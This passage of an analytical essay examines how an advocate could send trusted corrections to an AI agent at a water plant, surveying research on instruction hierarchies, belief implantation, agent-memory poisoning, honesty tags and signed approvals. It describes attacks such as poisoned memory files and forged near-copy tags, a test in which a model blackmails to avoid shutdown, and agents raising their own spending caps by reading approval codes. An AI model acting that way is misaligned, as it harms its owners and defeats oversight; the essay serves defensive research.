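To use a privileged channel safely, an AI has to accept the channel's true statements, doubt its false ones and recognise imitations of it. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in language models, mostly for other reasons. Some tests measure which sources a model obeys and others measure which it believes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

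### Whose instructions models follow

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI for this practice. The system prompt usually ranks first, followed by the user, the earlier conversation, and tool results.

Early tests found that models often didn't respect the intended priority between system prompts and user messages. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models, which followed individual constraints on their answers 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system prompt and user message conflicted, GPT-4o followed the constraint that should have had priority in only 40.8% of cases, and Llama-70B in 16.4%. Size didn't reliably help, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 45.8%. The models could follow the constraints, but they gave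 too little weight to their source.

*IHEval* (2025) added a paragraph to the prompt that explained which instructions take priority and told the model to resolve conflicts accordingly, but scores hardly changed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the averages with and without the paragraph were about three points apart. *IHEval* tested obedience rather than belief, but the result suggests that a designer can't create a privileged channel just by writing "always believe the advocate" in the system prompt.

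Training is the more promising route. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses one model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. To earn its reward, the model being trained has to reason about how the two prompts relate. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* still called the ranking of instructions brittle in July 2026, but the tests it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

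These rankings apply to only part of a message. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) splits each message into an instruction part, the behaviour it calls for, and a data part, the content to process but not act on. The same email can be pure data in one context and imply a request to share confidential details in another. A false chlorine reading has only a data part, so the rankings don't cover it.

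### The same false claim from different sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested how much the source of a false claim affects whether models adopt it. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, or an apparently credible source, such as an expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed. Models adopted it far more often from a credible source than from the user, and somewhat more often from the user than from the third party. When the researchers varied only the accuracy that the prompt attributed to a source, models more often followed sources described as more accurate.

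This is roughly how a listener following Bayes' rule would behave. But the experts and their track records were only text in a prompt, which an attacker could easily write too. A safe model would have to give this extra weight to the mark that identifies the privileged channel instead.

A message's type might also matter, regardless of any information it contains about its source. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a named item and allowed it to abstain. The conversation contained a false code. The model adopted this code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, but in none of 22 when it appeared in a statement the model had supposedly made earlier. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

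Tool results seemed to have special authority until Bronder tested them against plain text that the user had announced. In this study, the user said beforehand that two records would follow, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. So in this task, text that the user had announced was at least as convincing as a tool result. If an attacker can get the user to announce some other source, the model could trust that source as much as one carrying the advocate's marker.

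Bronder also tried adding a label to the tool result saying that nobody had checked the record, along with nine other fields. The model adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as without the label. In another 12 trials the record was correct, and the model used it 3 times with the label and 11 times without. Because the codes were arbitrary, the model could not tell which records were correct, so it makes more sense to combine the trials. Overall, the model used the record in 18 of 36 cases with the label and 25 of 36 without it. The label may have made the model more cautious, though a difference of this size could be chance. Such caution would lead the model to discard true records along with false ones.

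The most encouraging result comes from a separate run in which the model could call a reliable checking tool. The model called it in all 144 conversations and always gave the correct answer, including in the 96 that contained a false code. The tool played much the same role as an honest advocate whom the agent can consult. Bronder treats the run as descriptive because it also changed the instructions and other details. All of these experiments used one model on one artificial task. Since the tool was always right, they also don't show whether the model would have noticed if the tool had started giving false answers.

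*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested a lie from a trusted source in a simulated world where each agent had a setting for how far it trusted that source. The researchers gave a false claim, about a production lot that never existed, to agents that trusted the source, agents that distrusted it and agents with no trust check. The trusting and unchecked agents both accepted the claim and remained wrong for the whole simulated week. They also had similar numbers of refusals, with 838 to 963 per run for the trusting agents and 885 to 993 for the unchecked ones. The paper calls the trust check "a threshold, not a truth filter". The experiment had only 21 runs, including the controls, but a secure marker would also fail to filter out a trusted source's false claims.

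### A tag that models learn to believe

Sutradhar and Roger trained models to believe text inside a tag, which is the closest existing equivalent to a privileged channel. The training also made Qwen3-8B much less likely to abandon claims in the tag when a user disputed them. In a test with 80 false facts, the trained model still asserted the fact after two user challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

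A further stage of training raised this to 55%. It used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this might teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes.

After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. This is a failure by the study's standard, but an advocate wouldn't need the model to leave the prompt unmentioned. For a water plant, citing the prompt may be an advantage, because an agent that keeps track of where a belief came from can drop the belief if it later learns that someone has captured the channel.

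More worryingly, training seems to have weakened the model's ability to doubt what the tag contains. Sutradhar and Roger read the ten words most strongly present in the model's internal activity just after the tag closed, and counted those related to falsity. In the original Qwen3-8B, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training, it was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so this sign that the model could tell them apart had almost disappeared. That suits the researchers' purpose, and the word count is only an indirect measure of belief. But a plant agent with the same training would have little basis for doubting a captured channel.

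The trained models still treated tagged and untagged text differently. With another set of false statements, the original model's count of signs of disbelief was 1.46 when the statements were inside the tag and 1.74 when they were in a system prompt without it. In the trained models, the count fell to almost zero inside the tag and to between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it. The training therefore spilled over, removing about four fifths of the signs of disbelief in untagged text's case as well. In an earlier trial, training at a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, made the model assert false facts even without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger limited this spillover by choosing a lower rate and mixing in ordinary conversations with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag.

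One side experiment compared the effects of stating a fact and giving an order. Qwen3.6-27B, after both stages of training, played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. A statement that the situation was real had no clear effect, wherever it appeared. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message and 13 without it.

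They then gave the model one of four goals, either as an instruction in the system prompt or as a statement in the tag of the assistant's goal. The model resorted to blackmail in 42 of 240 runs with the instruction and 23 of 240 with the statement. Most of the effect came from a goal that put results ahead of ethics, which led to blackmail in 23 of 60 runs as an instruction and 14 of 60 as a statement, compared with 11 of 60 when the model had no goal. In this case at least, an instruction in the system prompt had more control over the model's behaviour than a statement in a channel it had been trained to believe. That is mildly good news for anyone who wants an advocate to inform an agent without commanding it.

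### Training models to accept corrections and resist lies

A safe channel needs more than a tag whose contents the model always believes. The model should also judge those contents, and several researchers have tried to train this ability directly.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn a model produced several possible replies, so every conversation branched. They scored each reply by whether it gave the correct answer and how many correct answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models were trained only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, some only on examples of accepting a right one, and some on an equal mixture.

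They tested the results on conversations in which the other speaker was wrong half the time and right half the time. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Training | When the other speaker was wrong | When the other speaker was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist rejected most true corrections and was no better at rejecting false ones. On a separate misinformation test, however, the rate at which it adopted false claims fell from 60.8% to 15.1%. Training on both kinds of example reduced that rate to 22.7% without making the model reject most true corrections.

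Another test shows why resistance alone is a poor measure. When a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%. The model that had learned to resist barely changed its answers, but its accuracy was only 43.9% before the challenge, partly because in some training runs it had learned to refuse questions altogether, which also made it hard to mislead. The model with balanced training stayed at about 73% before and after the challenge.

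Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied when a model with balanced training changes its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the model would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia questions, because the model's training data usually includes something relevant. It would help much less with the chlorine level in a particular pipe this morning, where the lie and the correction may be equally plausible.

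Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended this work to questions about safety. They used 2,246 multiple-choice questions, half for training and half for testing. If a model answered correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong answer over three turns, and if it answered incorrectly, they argued for the right one. They repeated this with seven styles of persuasion on nine models.

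GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers to knowledge questions and accepted 85% of the true corrections. It was harder both to mislead and to correct on safety questions, where it abandoned only 12% of its correct answers and accepted only 26% of the corrections. Repeating a wrong answer, with no argument, changed 76% of the correct answers given by smaller open models.

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B. They gave one version a system prompt telling it to be cautious but open to correct information, and trained others to resist false claims or to do both:

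| Version | True corrections accepted, safety | False claims accepted, safety | True corrections accepted, knowledge | False claims accepted, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 87.3% | 81.1% | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| Resisting only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Both | 70.3% | 14.0% | 89.4% | 73.5% |

On safety questions, training the model only to resist persuasion made it almost never accept false claims, but it also almost never accepted true corrections. Training it both to resist persuasion and to accept corrections made it about five times as likely to accept a true correction as a false claim, whereas the original model was more likely to accept the false claim. On knowledge questions, the same training achieved a ratio of only about 1.2. The model may have found unsafe answers easier to recognise than factual errors in a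 subject like chemistry, and a lie about a sensor is more like a factual error.

These results show that designers don't have to set the same level of gullibility for true and false messages, but how well the two can be separated depends heavily on the subject. Tan and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are simpler than real conversations, and both studies used models that developers have since replaced. Neither study gave the honest persuader a mark that the dishonest one lacked, so the models had to rely on content alone. A channel would add evidence about the source, but these results don't show how well a model would combine that evidence with the content.

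### Beliefs implanted by training

Someone who can retrain the model doesn't have to persuade it. *Believe It or Not* compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B each of 24 false beliefs. The first was a system prompt, which the researchers chose as the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was directly editing the weights associated with the fact. The third was training the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

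Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Putting the false fact in the system prompt worked well at first, and the model used the fact in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on it only indirectly. But the model often gave up the belief when the researchers told it to answer from common sense, or when a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived both challenges, and the model often argued back with details from its training. Longer reasoning didn't help it find the error, and made almost no difference in a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B and six false facts.

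The facts that training failed to implant were mainly those that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible claims about recent events were much more durable. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for a simple pattern in its internal activity that separated the false ones from the truth. They found one for most of the false facts, but not for three of the five about events shortly before the end of the model's training data, or for any about events after it.

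These findings create two problems for an advocate. If an attacker has planted a falsehood through training, her correction has to overcome the kind of belief that survived sustained argument in these tests, and the falsehood may concern the kind of recent event about which inspecting the model reveals least. She also can't easily use training for her own corrections. Training on 80,000 documents might make a correction stick, but it is too slow for a plant where the dose is already rising. A message in the prompt works immediately but is easier for an attacker to argue away. Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the durability of training with the speed of a prompt by training their model in advance, before anyone knows what the facts will be.

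### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent's stored memory is an intermediate case between a message and a change to the weights. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied stored memory in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and was the most widely used of its kind in early 2026. OpenClaw keeps files that it reads at the start of every session and updates as it learns. The researchers connected it to working email, the payment service Stripe in test mode and a computer's files, using only accounts they controlled.

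The researchers separated what the agent believes from whom it trusts. "Knowledge" covers learned facts and habits, and an attacker might poison it by recording that a risky payment operation is routine. "Identity" covers the agent's values, its rules and its owner's profile, and an attacker might poison it by listing their own address as one the owner has approved. The researchers also poisoned "capability", the add-on programs the agent can run. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out a harmful action, such as sending private data to an outsider, without refusing or stopping to ask.

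Each model faced 12 harmful scenarios without poisoning and 76 variants with it, and the researchers averaged five runs:

| Target of poisoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
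| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The models accepted 87.5% to 100% of the attempts to plant false facts in the agent (knowledge poisoning). They accepted attempts to change whom the agent trusts (identity poisoning) somewhat less often, at 65.4% to 96.2%, but the difference was too small to protect them.

Poisoned trust is the more direct threat to a privileged channel. In the identity attacks, the agent still identified the data as sensitive but treated the destination as approved by its owner. At a water plant, an attacker who could edit the file that names the advocate wouldn't need to steal her password. Wang and colleagues add that this kind of falsehood is harder to detect, because an agent can check a false record of past payments against a log but can't look up whom its owner prefers to trust.

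The same study found that true information in an agent's memory helped against false information, but a check before acting helped more. Adding true facts about safety to Sonnet 4.5's memory, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 35.8% and of identity attacks from 85.4% to 36.2%. A security add-on with a checklist for the agent to go through before acting cut these rates to 17.5% and 9.2%. Neither defence did much against capability attacks, which still succeeded 76.9% of the time with the added facts and 63.8% with the add-on, because a hidden program can run without the model reading it.

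The researchers also told the agent to be wary of changing its knowledge and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. This reduced the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5% on average. But the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%, so the agent hardly distinguished between them. An owner could restore many of the legitimate changes by approving them one by one, but an attacker would then try to obtain the owner's approval.

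A correction might work even if the false entry stays in memory. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), models answered questions using only a memory shared by several agents. When the memory held one false belief and nothing to contradict it, they repeated it in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. When the memory also held a true belief that contradicted it, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests, and in another 46 tests they gave both answers.

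This protection weakened as false entries accumulated. When memory held three or more false beliefs and one true one, 42% of the time the models gave only a false answer. An attacker who can keep writing to the memory could therefore undermine a correction by adding false entries, unless the agent gives the advocate's entry more weight. The study measured the benefit of a true entry only in scenarios where a later confirmation arrived, so a single unconfirmed correction might help less.

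### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these experiments compares the same agents under attack with and without an advocate's channel. Bronder's test of a checking tool comes close, but the tool never gave false answers and no attacker tried to discredit it. Sutradhar and Roger used their tag to plant false facts and didn't test whether a true fact in the tag could correct a falsehood from another source. The safety facts that Wang and colleagues added were general warnings written in advance, whereas an advocate would have to tell the agent that a particular belief was wrong.

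A direct test would run the same attack on the agent's ordinary inputs under four conditions. In the first, the agent would have no channel. In the second, an honest advocate would use the channel to correct the agent when her own evidence allowed. Comparing these two would show how much harm the channel prevents. In the third, the attacker would control the channel, which would show how often the agent acts on a lie that carries the channel's real mark. In the fourth, the attacker would forge a message from the advocate in an email or a tool result. The agent would need to operate realistic equipment, because a model that answers a question correctly may still set a pump wrongly. The test would also need runs without any attack, to measure the harm from the advocate's honest mistakes.

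The forgery condition would need especially many trials. If an agent rejected all of 100 forged messages, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that failure rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

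## Honesty tags, a proposed channel for true statements

The most detailed design for a channel like the advocate's comes from people who want to bargain with AIs. In his essay for Redwood Research, Finnveden imagines that a developer has accidentally built an AI whose goals differ from the developer's. The developer might offer the AI something in return for evidence of this, perhaps computing time or money for a cause of the AI's choice. Both sides could gain from the deal. But the AI might reasonably suspect that the offer is another invented test, and fear that it will hand over the evidence and never receive what it was promised.

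Finnveden's remedy is an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters. The developer would promise to be honest with an AI whenever it had shown the AI this string, and never to deceive an AI about which string was real. He also proposes that developers avoid experiments with fake versions of deals they might one day want to offer, and that they compensate AIs that come to harm by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

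He judges such policies mainly by three tests. First, an AI that understands the policy should be able to trust people when trust matters most. Second, the AI should be able to infer what the policy is and when it applies. This favours simple rules, because the AI may get only weak evidence about what its developer is doing. Third, the policy should let developers tell AIs falsehoods when safety depends on it, for example by staging a fake opportunity to seize power to see whether an AI takes it. The string does well on the last two tests, because the rule is short and doesn't restrict what developers say without the string. Whether it passes the first depends on whether the AI believes that the developer keeps its promise.

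### What the developer would promise

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, turns the idea into rules for an imaginary developer called MAGMA. A pair of honesty tags, one before a statement and one after it, replaces the string. MAGMA promises not to intentionally lie or otherwise deceive AIs between the tags. So it couldn't use the tags to tell the water plant's agent "attackers have broken into your sensor network" if they had done so last year and engineers had since locked them out.

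The tags also let a developer vouch for a single sentence, whereas Finnveden's string would commit the developer to honesty throughout any context in which it appeared. At the plant, that context also contains hundreds of sensor readings that the developer can't vouch for.

But a true statement can appear in a misleading context. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt once offered a Claude model a deal to reveal its misalignment, and he kept his main commitments. The prompt around the offer, however, contained false statements about Anthropic's training goals. Finnveden suggests that future experiments of this kind include a disclaimer telling the model that other information may be inaccurate but that these commitments will be kept.

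MAGMA allows itself two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns, because people will discuss the tags online and MAGMA wants the model to see those discussions unaltered. MAGMA may also put lies between the tags when it tests a model that has to withstand every possible input, if it can't filter the tags out of that model's inputs. Before doing so, it must train the model not to expect tagged statements to be true.

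MAGMA would use the tags only when an AI might well disbelieve it and the disbelief would be harmful. Frequent use would make the absence of tags a sign of lying. If half of all true warnings carried the tags and no false ones did, the absence of tags would halve the odds that a warning was true. If only 1% of true warnings carried them, the odds would fall by 1%. If an advocate tagged every warning, the AI could take an untagged email as a sign of lying when her channel was down.

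### Honest mistakes

MAGMA promises that its tagged statements are sincere, not that they are correct. If someone there passes on a false report in good faith, MAGMA has kept its promise, but the agent has still received a falsehood inside the tags. Even rare false warnings limit how confident the agent should be in a true one, and a rule against lying doesn't prevent false warnings caused by a dirty bottle.

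MAGMA should therefore train its models to read the tags as "the developer believes this", and to still consider how the developer could know it. Forethought wants models to learn what the tags mean, which is compatible with this reading. But a model could easily learn the simpler rule that anything inside the tags is true, as Sutradhar and Roger's model seems to have done.

### Teaching the tags and guarding them

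A model would first learn about the tags in pre-training. Under Forethought's draft, MAGMA would try to include material about the tags and the policy, along with internal records such as usage logs, staff conversations and code where this isn't too costly. It would also promise not to filter out examples of its own violations of the policy. Forethought hopes that an advanced model could tell a large body of genuine discussion from a fake one, or would think it unlikely that a company had gone to the trouble of faking it. The model would then have evidence about whether MAGMA keeps its word. That hope seems doubtful for current models, since invented documents were effective at implanting false beliefs in the experiments in *Believe It or Not*.

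Later training would teach the model to recognise the tags and to recall the policy when it is relevant, such as when someone offers it a deal. MAGMA could check this by asking the model about the policy and by reading its written reasoning. Too much of this training could make the model think about the policy all the time, which may lead it to discuss the policy with users who want help with something else.

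Only designated "Honesty Protocol Administrators" could use the tags, and they would set a reasonably high bar for using them. MAGMA's information security team would have to stop everyone else, mainly by filtering the tags out of messages from users and internal tools. It could add the tags to an existing content filter and have it catch similar strings too, or it could reserve a new token for them. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads, and a reserved token can be set up so that ordinary typing can't produce it.

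The filter also answers a common first worry about the idea. A reader of the Redwood Research essay doubted that humanity could coordinate on an honesty string, because one person lying with it would be enough to spoil it. Finnveden replied that this is why companies should filter it, so that most people can't send it to the model. This works only where the company controls the inputs. People who download a model and run it on their own computers can put anything between the tags. In that case, Forethought would have MAGMA discourage misuse and train the model to understand that enforcement is weak, which is honest but makes the tags much less useful.

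MAGMA would log every authorised use of the tags and every unauthorised use it discovers. Each quarter a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report on whether the company had followed the policy. MAGMA would also promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Another reader of the Redwood Research essay thought reputation alone wouldn't be enough and wanted any such policy to be enforceable. The reader wouldn't lend a million dollars on good faith even to the many people they knew who keep their word. Forethought mentions in a footnote that MAGMA could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations.

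### One warning, from the bottle to the agent

Suppose MAGMA built the plant's agent, and the advocate has found normal chlorine in her bottle while the sensors report a shortage. She isn't one of MAGMA's administrators, so she has to ask one of them to send her warning. An attacker could interfere at every stage of its journey:

1. The advocate calls an administrator and reports what she found. An attacker could impersonate her, or could have deceived her beforehand.
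2. The administrator decides whether the warning justifies the tags. He has never seen the water, and the draft gives him no procedure for checking whether a statement is true. An attacker could bribe him, threaten him, steal his login or tell him a convincing story.
3. MAGMA's software puts the tags around the warning and lets it past the filter. Anyone who can edit that software, or the list of administrators, could send a message of their own. Finnveden concedes that some employees may have enough access to get round the filter easily.
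4. The software records the message in the log. An attacker who controls the software could skip this step.
5. The warning joins the sensor readings and emails in the single string of text that the agent reads. An attacker inside the program that assembles the string could change the words between the tags, because the tags show where a statement begins and ends but don't depend on what it says.
6. The agent reads the warning. It can't see the administrator, the filter or the log. If a near-copy of the tags has slipped through, or someone has tampered with the agent's training, it could take an attacker's words for MAGMA's.
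7. At the end of the quarter, the compliance officer reviews the log, which won't expose a lie that the administrator believed.

The quarterly review comes far too late for a water plant. If attacks are equally likely on every day of the quarter, the officer looks at a lie about 45 days after it is told, on average. An agent that takes one consequential action an hour would take about 1,080 in that time. The review may still deter employees from abusing the tags, and it suits a company that wants to show it keeps its promises.

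The administrator and the compliance officer also work for the same company, so someone with enough power there could gain control of both. One of Redwood Research's readers argued that an AI can't really consent to a deal with a developer that controls its training so completely. The reader proposed neutral arbiters, who would not develop AI themselves but would know enough to avoid being fooled by developers or AIs. An advocate employed by the city looks more like one of these arbiters than an administrator at MAGMA does. Finnveden mentions an arrangement that might suit her, in which a company lets selected outsiders use the string if they agree to let it audit their requests to check for lies. The administrator would then not have to guess about the water, but attackers would have one more login they could steal.

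### Publishing the tags

MAGMA also has to decide whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give the AI more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also give imitators the exact text they need. Finnveden would publish his string, since the company can filter it from users' messages. Forethought leaves the choice open.

For an AI bargaining with MAGMA, a public commitment is some evidence that MAGMA will keep its word, because breaking the commitment would be embarrassing. The plant's agent mostly needs assurance that outsiders can't write the tags, and publishing them doesn't provide that. A secret tag might suit the plant better, but the model has to recognise the tag, so an attacker might be able to coax the model into printing it.

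Forethought describes a compromise in which MAGMA keeps the string secret but publishes its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the string but that is practically impossible to reverse. This would publicly commit MAGMA to one string without revealing it. A model that received the string could compute its hash and compare it with the published one. But a language model can't easily do that computation itself, so it would need an external tool, and MAGMA could fake the tool's output.

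### Filtering a string or checking a key

People often suggest to Finnveden that a cryptographic key would be better than a string. A few people would hold a private key, and the model would have the matching public key and trust only someone who could prove they held the private one. That proof should be much harder to fake than a string, which works for anyone who gets it past the filter.

Finnveden objects that he knows of no scheme a language model could check in its own forward pass, the single run through its network that produces the next piece of text. The model would have to use a tool to check the key and then trust the result. He guesses that protecting the tool from tampering is about as easy as filtering a string, in which case using a key adds little. He allows that someone may find a cleverer method.

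His argument is convincing when an AI distrusts its developer, because the developer runs both the filter and the tool. It is weaker at the water plant, where the developer is on the agent's side and the attackers are outsiders. There, a separate program could verify the advocate's signed message before adding the tags, so the model wouldn't have to. Any change to the message on its way to that program would break the signature.

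### Near-copies and false markers

An attacker who can't type the real tags can type near-copies, such as tags with an extra space or a different capital letter. Forethought proposes that MAGMA train the model to distinguish near-copies from the real tags, and also filter many of them out. Both defenses matter because each attempt takes little effort. To use invented figures, if the filter stops 99% of near-copies and the model believes 5% of the rest, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and an attacker can expect five successes in 10,000 attempts. A reserved token would prevent users from entering the exact tags, but a model might still partly trust ordinary text that looks like them.

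A filter also cannot stop an outsider from claiming that a quite different string is the official one. Finnveden would train AIs to be sceptical of such claims and to trust only the string their developer chose.

That training gives the developer considerable power. Suppose an outside safety organisation uses its own marker to prove its identity to MAGMA's models. MAGMA could train the models on invented documents that give the wrong marker for this organisation. The organisation's real messages would then look like forgeries, and MAGMA could impersonate it by using the wrong marker. Forethought's draft rules out the closest version of this. In it, MAGMA promises not to deliberately train models to mistake another string for an honesty tag, not to exploit a model that has made this mistake, and to take reasonable steps against outsiders who try to cause it by poisoning the training data.

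Even a developer that keeps these promises decides who can prove their identity. Under the draft, if other important organisations adopt the policy and share their tags with MAGMA, MAGMA will filter those tags out too. This stops users from forging them, but those organisations then can't use their own tags to address MAGMA's models unless MAGMA makes an exception. The city would be in the same position, so if MAGMA itself had misled the plant's agent, the advocate would need MAGMA's permission to send a tagged correction.

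### Testing a channel without lying in it

Developers learn a lot about AIs by putting them in situations that aren't real, and they can continue to do this as long as they keep the tags out of the experiments. But researchers can still deceive a model without using MAGMA's tags, by convincing it that another company built it and has promised to be honest. A model that knew about such experiments might wonder whether MAGMA's policy was also invented. Forethought's compromise is that the models MAGMA releases will understand the real policy, while MAGMA may create research versions that don't, provided that it never makes them deceptive offers of cooperation.

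Forethought is much less sure what to do about beliefs that researchers insert without words, by further training or by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. A model can't check whether such a belief came with the tags. Forethought tentatively suggests that MAGMA should insert such a belief only if MAGMA could properly have told the same thing to a model that didn't know the policy.

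The promise also makes it hard to test what happens after a capture. To find out how often the plant's agent acts on a lie from a captured channel, somebody has to put lies between the tags, and MAGMA can't do this to an ordinary model without breaking its promise. The exception for red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) covers only models that have learned not to trust the tags, and their reactions would reveal little about an agent that does trust them. MAGMA also can't train a similar model to trust a different tag, because it has promised not to. Outside researchers could still run the test on a model that MAGMA didn't build, much as Sutradhar and Roger did when they planted false facts in their own tag.

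Finnveden accepts part of this drawback. He thinks a developer has to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible kind of input and being able to communicate credibly with it. He guesses that a single model will rarely need both. An agent that runs a water supply may well be an exception, since it has to withstand almost any lie and still believe the advocate.

### The state of the proposal

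Forethought calls the draft a rough research note. Its authors spent a few days on it, aren't sure that it is the best approach, and hope mainly to start further research. They haven't worked out how MAGMA could change the policy or which of its promises would bind it most firmly, though they strongly recommend that any real policy settle both points. They report no experiments. They think credible communication could be useful outside deal-making, but the rules cover only rare messages from a developer to its own models. The authors don't claim that the tags would protect an AI whose other inputs are under attack.

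No AI company appears to have adopted such a policy. Anthropic may come closest. Its constitution lists obligations to Claude, including telling Claude "the things it needs to know about its situation". That commitment could cover a warning about spoofed sensors, but it doesn't give Claude a way to tell Anthropic's warning from an impostor's.

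## Dividing, authenticating and limiting the channel

The honesty-tag design depends heavily on one administrator and the software around him. Designers could make a channel harder to capture by proving who wrote each message and by requiring several advocates to agree. They could also limit what a message can make the AI do, on the assumption that someone will eventually capture the channel. All of these measures leave some routes to capture open, and most of them make true corrections slower or rarer.

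### Signing a message

A digital signature lets the water plant check who wrote a message without trusting the network that carried it. The advocate's device creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays secret, and the plant gets a copy of the public key. To sign "the sensors are being spoofed", the device combines those exact words with the private key to produce a short code called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the words, but producing one that fits is practically impossible without the private key.

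Signatures stop impersonators who don't have the key and intruders who alter the advocate's messages on their way to the agent, but someone could still record a signed warning during last year's drill and resend it during a real shortage. Each message therefore also needs a serial number or a timestamp, and the program that checks signatures has to reject repeats.

The computer on which the advocate signs is a bigger problem, because intruders who control it can show her one message and have her sign another. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that need a person's approval before certain actions. In one test, a wallet service required a passcode emailed to the owner before it would raise an agent's spending cap, and nine of ten models with access to the email raised the cap themselves at least once.

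An approval system should accept an honest person's approval, and it should never accept a message unless she saw it and approved it, even if an attacker controls her computer. It provably can't do both if she starts with no secret of her own and everything between her and the service passes through the compromised computer. The computer sees everything she sees, so it can work out exactly what she would send if she approved, and send that in her name.

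A separate trusted device, such as a phone or a hardware key, can solve the problem if it has a safe link to both the person and the service. For the link to the person, either the device must be able to show her something the attacker can't read, or she must be able to tell it something the attacker can't forge. The same goes for the link to the service. For example, the device could display the message with a fresh code, which she would type into her compromised laptop only if she agreed to the message. The attacker could then read the code, but it would work only for the message she saw.

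A confirmation button on the device isn't enough by itself, because it records only that she agreed to something. Attackers who control the screen could display "pump 3 inspected" while the device signs "your sensors are being spoofed". The service also needs evidence, usually from the manufacturer, that a genuine device created the key. Otherwise, attackers could register their own key. Breckenridge and colleagues find that ordinary authenticator apps and codes sent by text message or email don't meet these requirements, but some hardware wallets could.

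Their own prototype, Countersign, is a phone app that shows the message, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs with a key that can't leave the phone's secure hardware. An advocate who is tired of approving messages therefore can't give a copy of the key to an assistant program, or later blame such a program for something she approved. The core is only about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 on each type of phone, so the cost of building it shouldn't deter a water plant.

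Countersign still relies on the phone's operating system to show the right message. On Android, its checks can miss tampering since the phone last restarted, and on an iPhone they can miss any tampering since the owner registered. It has no way to recover a lost key, so an advocate who loses her phone has to register a new one before she can warn anyone. Attackers can also block or delay messages. A signed "nothing to report" message every hour would let the agent notice when messages stop arriving, but someone would have to approve 24 of them a day.

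None of this shows that a message is true. Breckenridge and colleagues don't address whether people understand what they approve or just approve everything. An advocate who has been coerced or deceived still sees the false message on her trusted screen and approves it with her fingerprint. In the earlier one-year example, an agent that almost always believed a single advocate faced 5.8 units of expected harm, of which 3.8 came from a 2% risk of capture. If theft and impersonation made up half of that risk, perfect authentication would reduce the total to 3.9. The reduction would be smaller if attackers who couldn't steal a key tried bribery instead.

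### Requiring two advocates out of three

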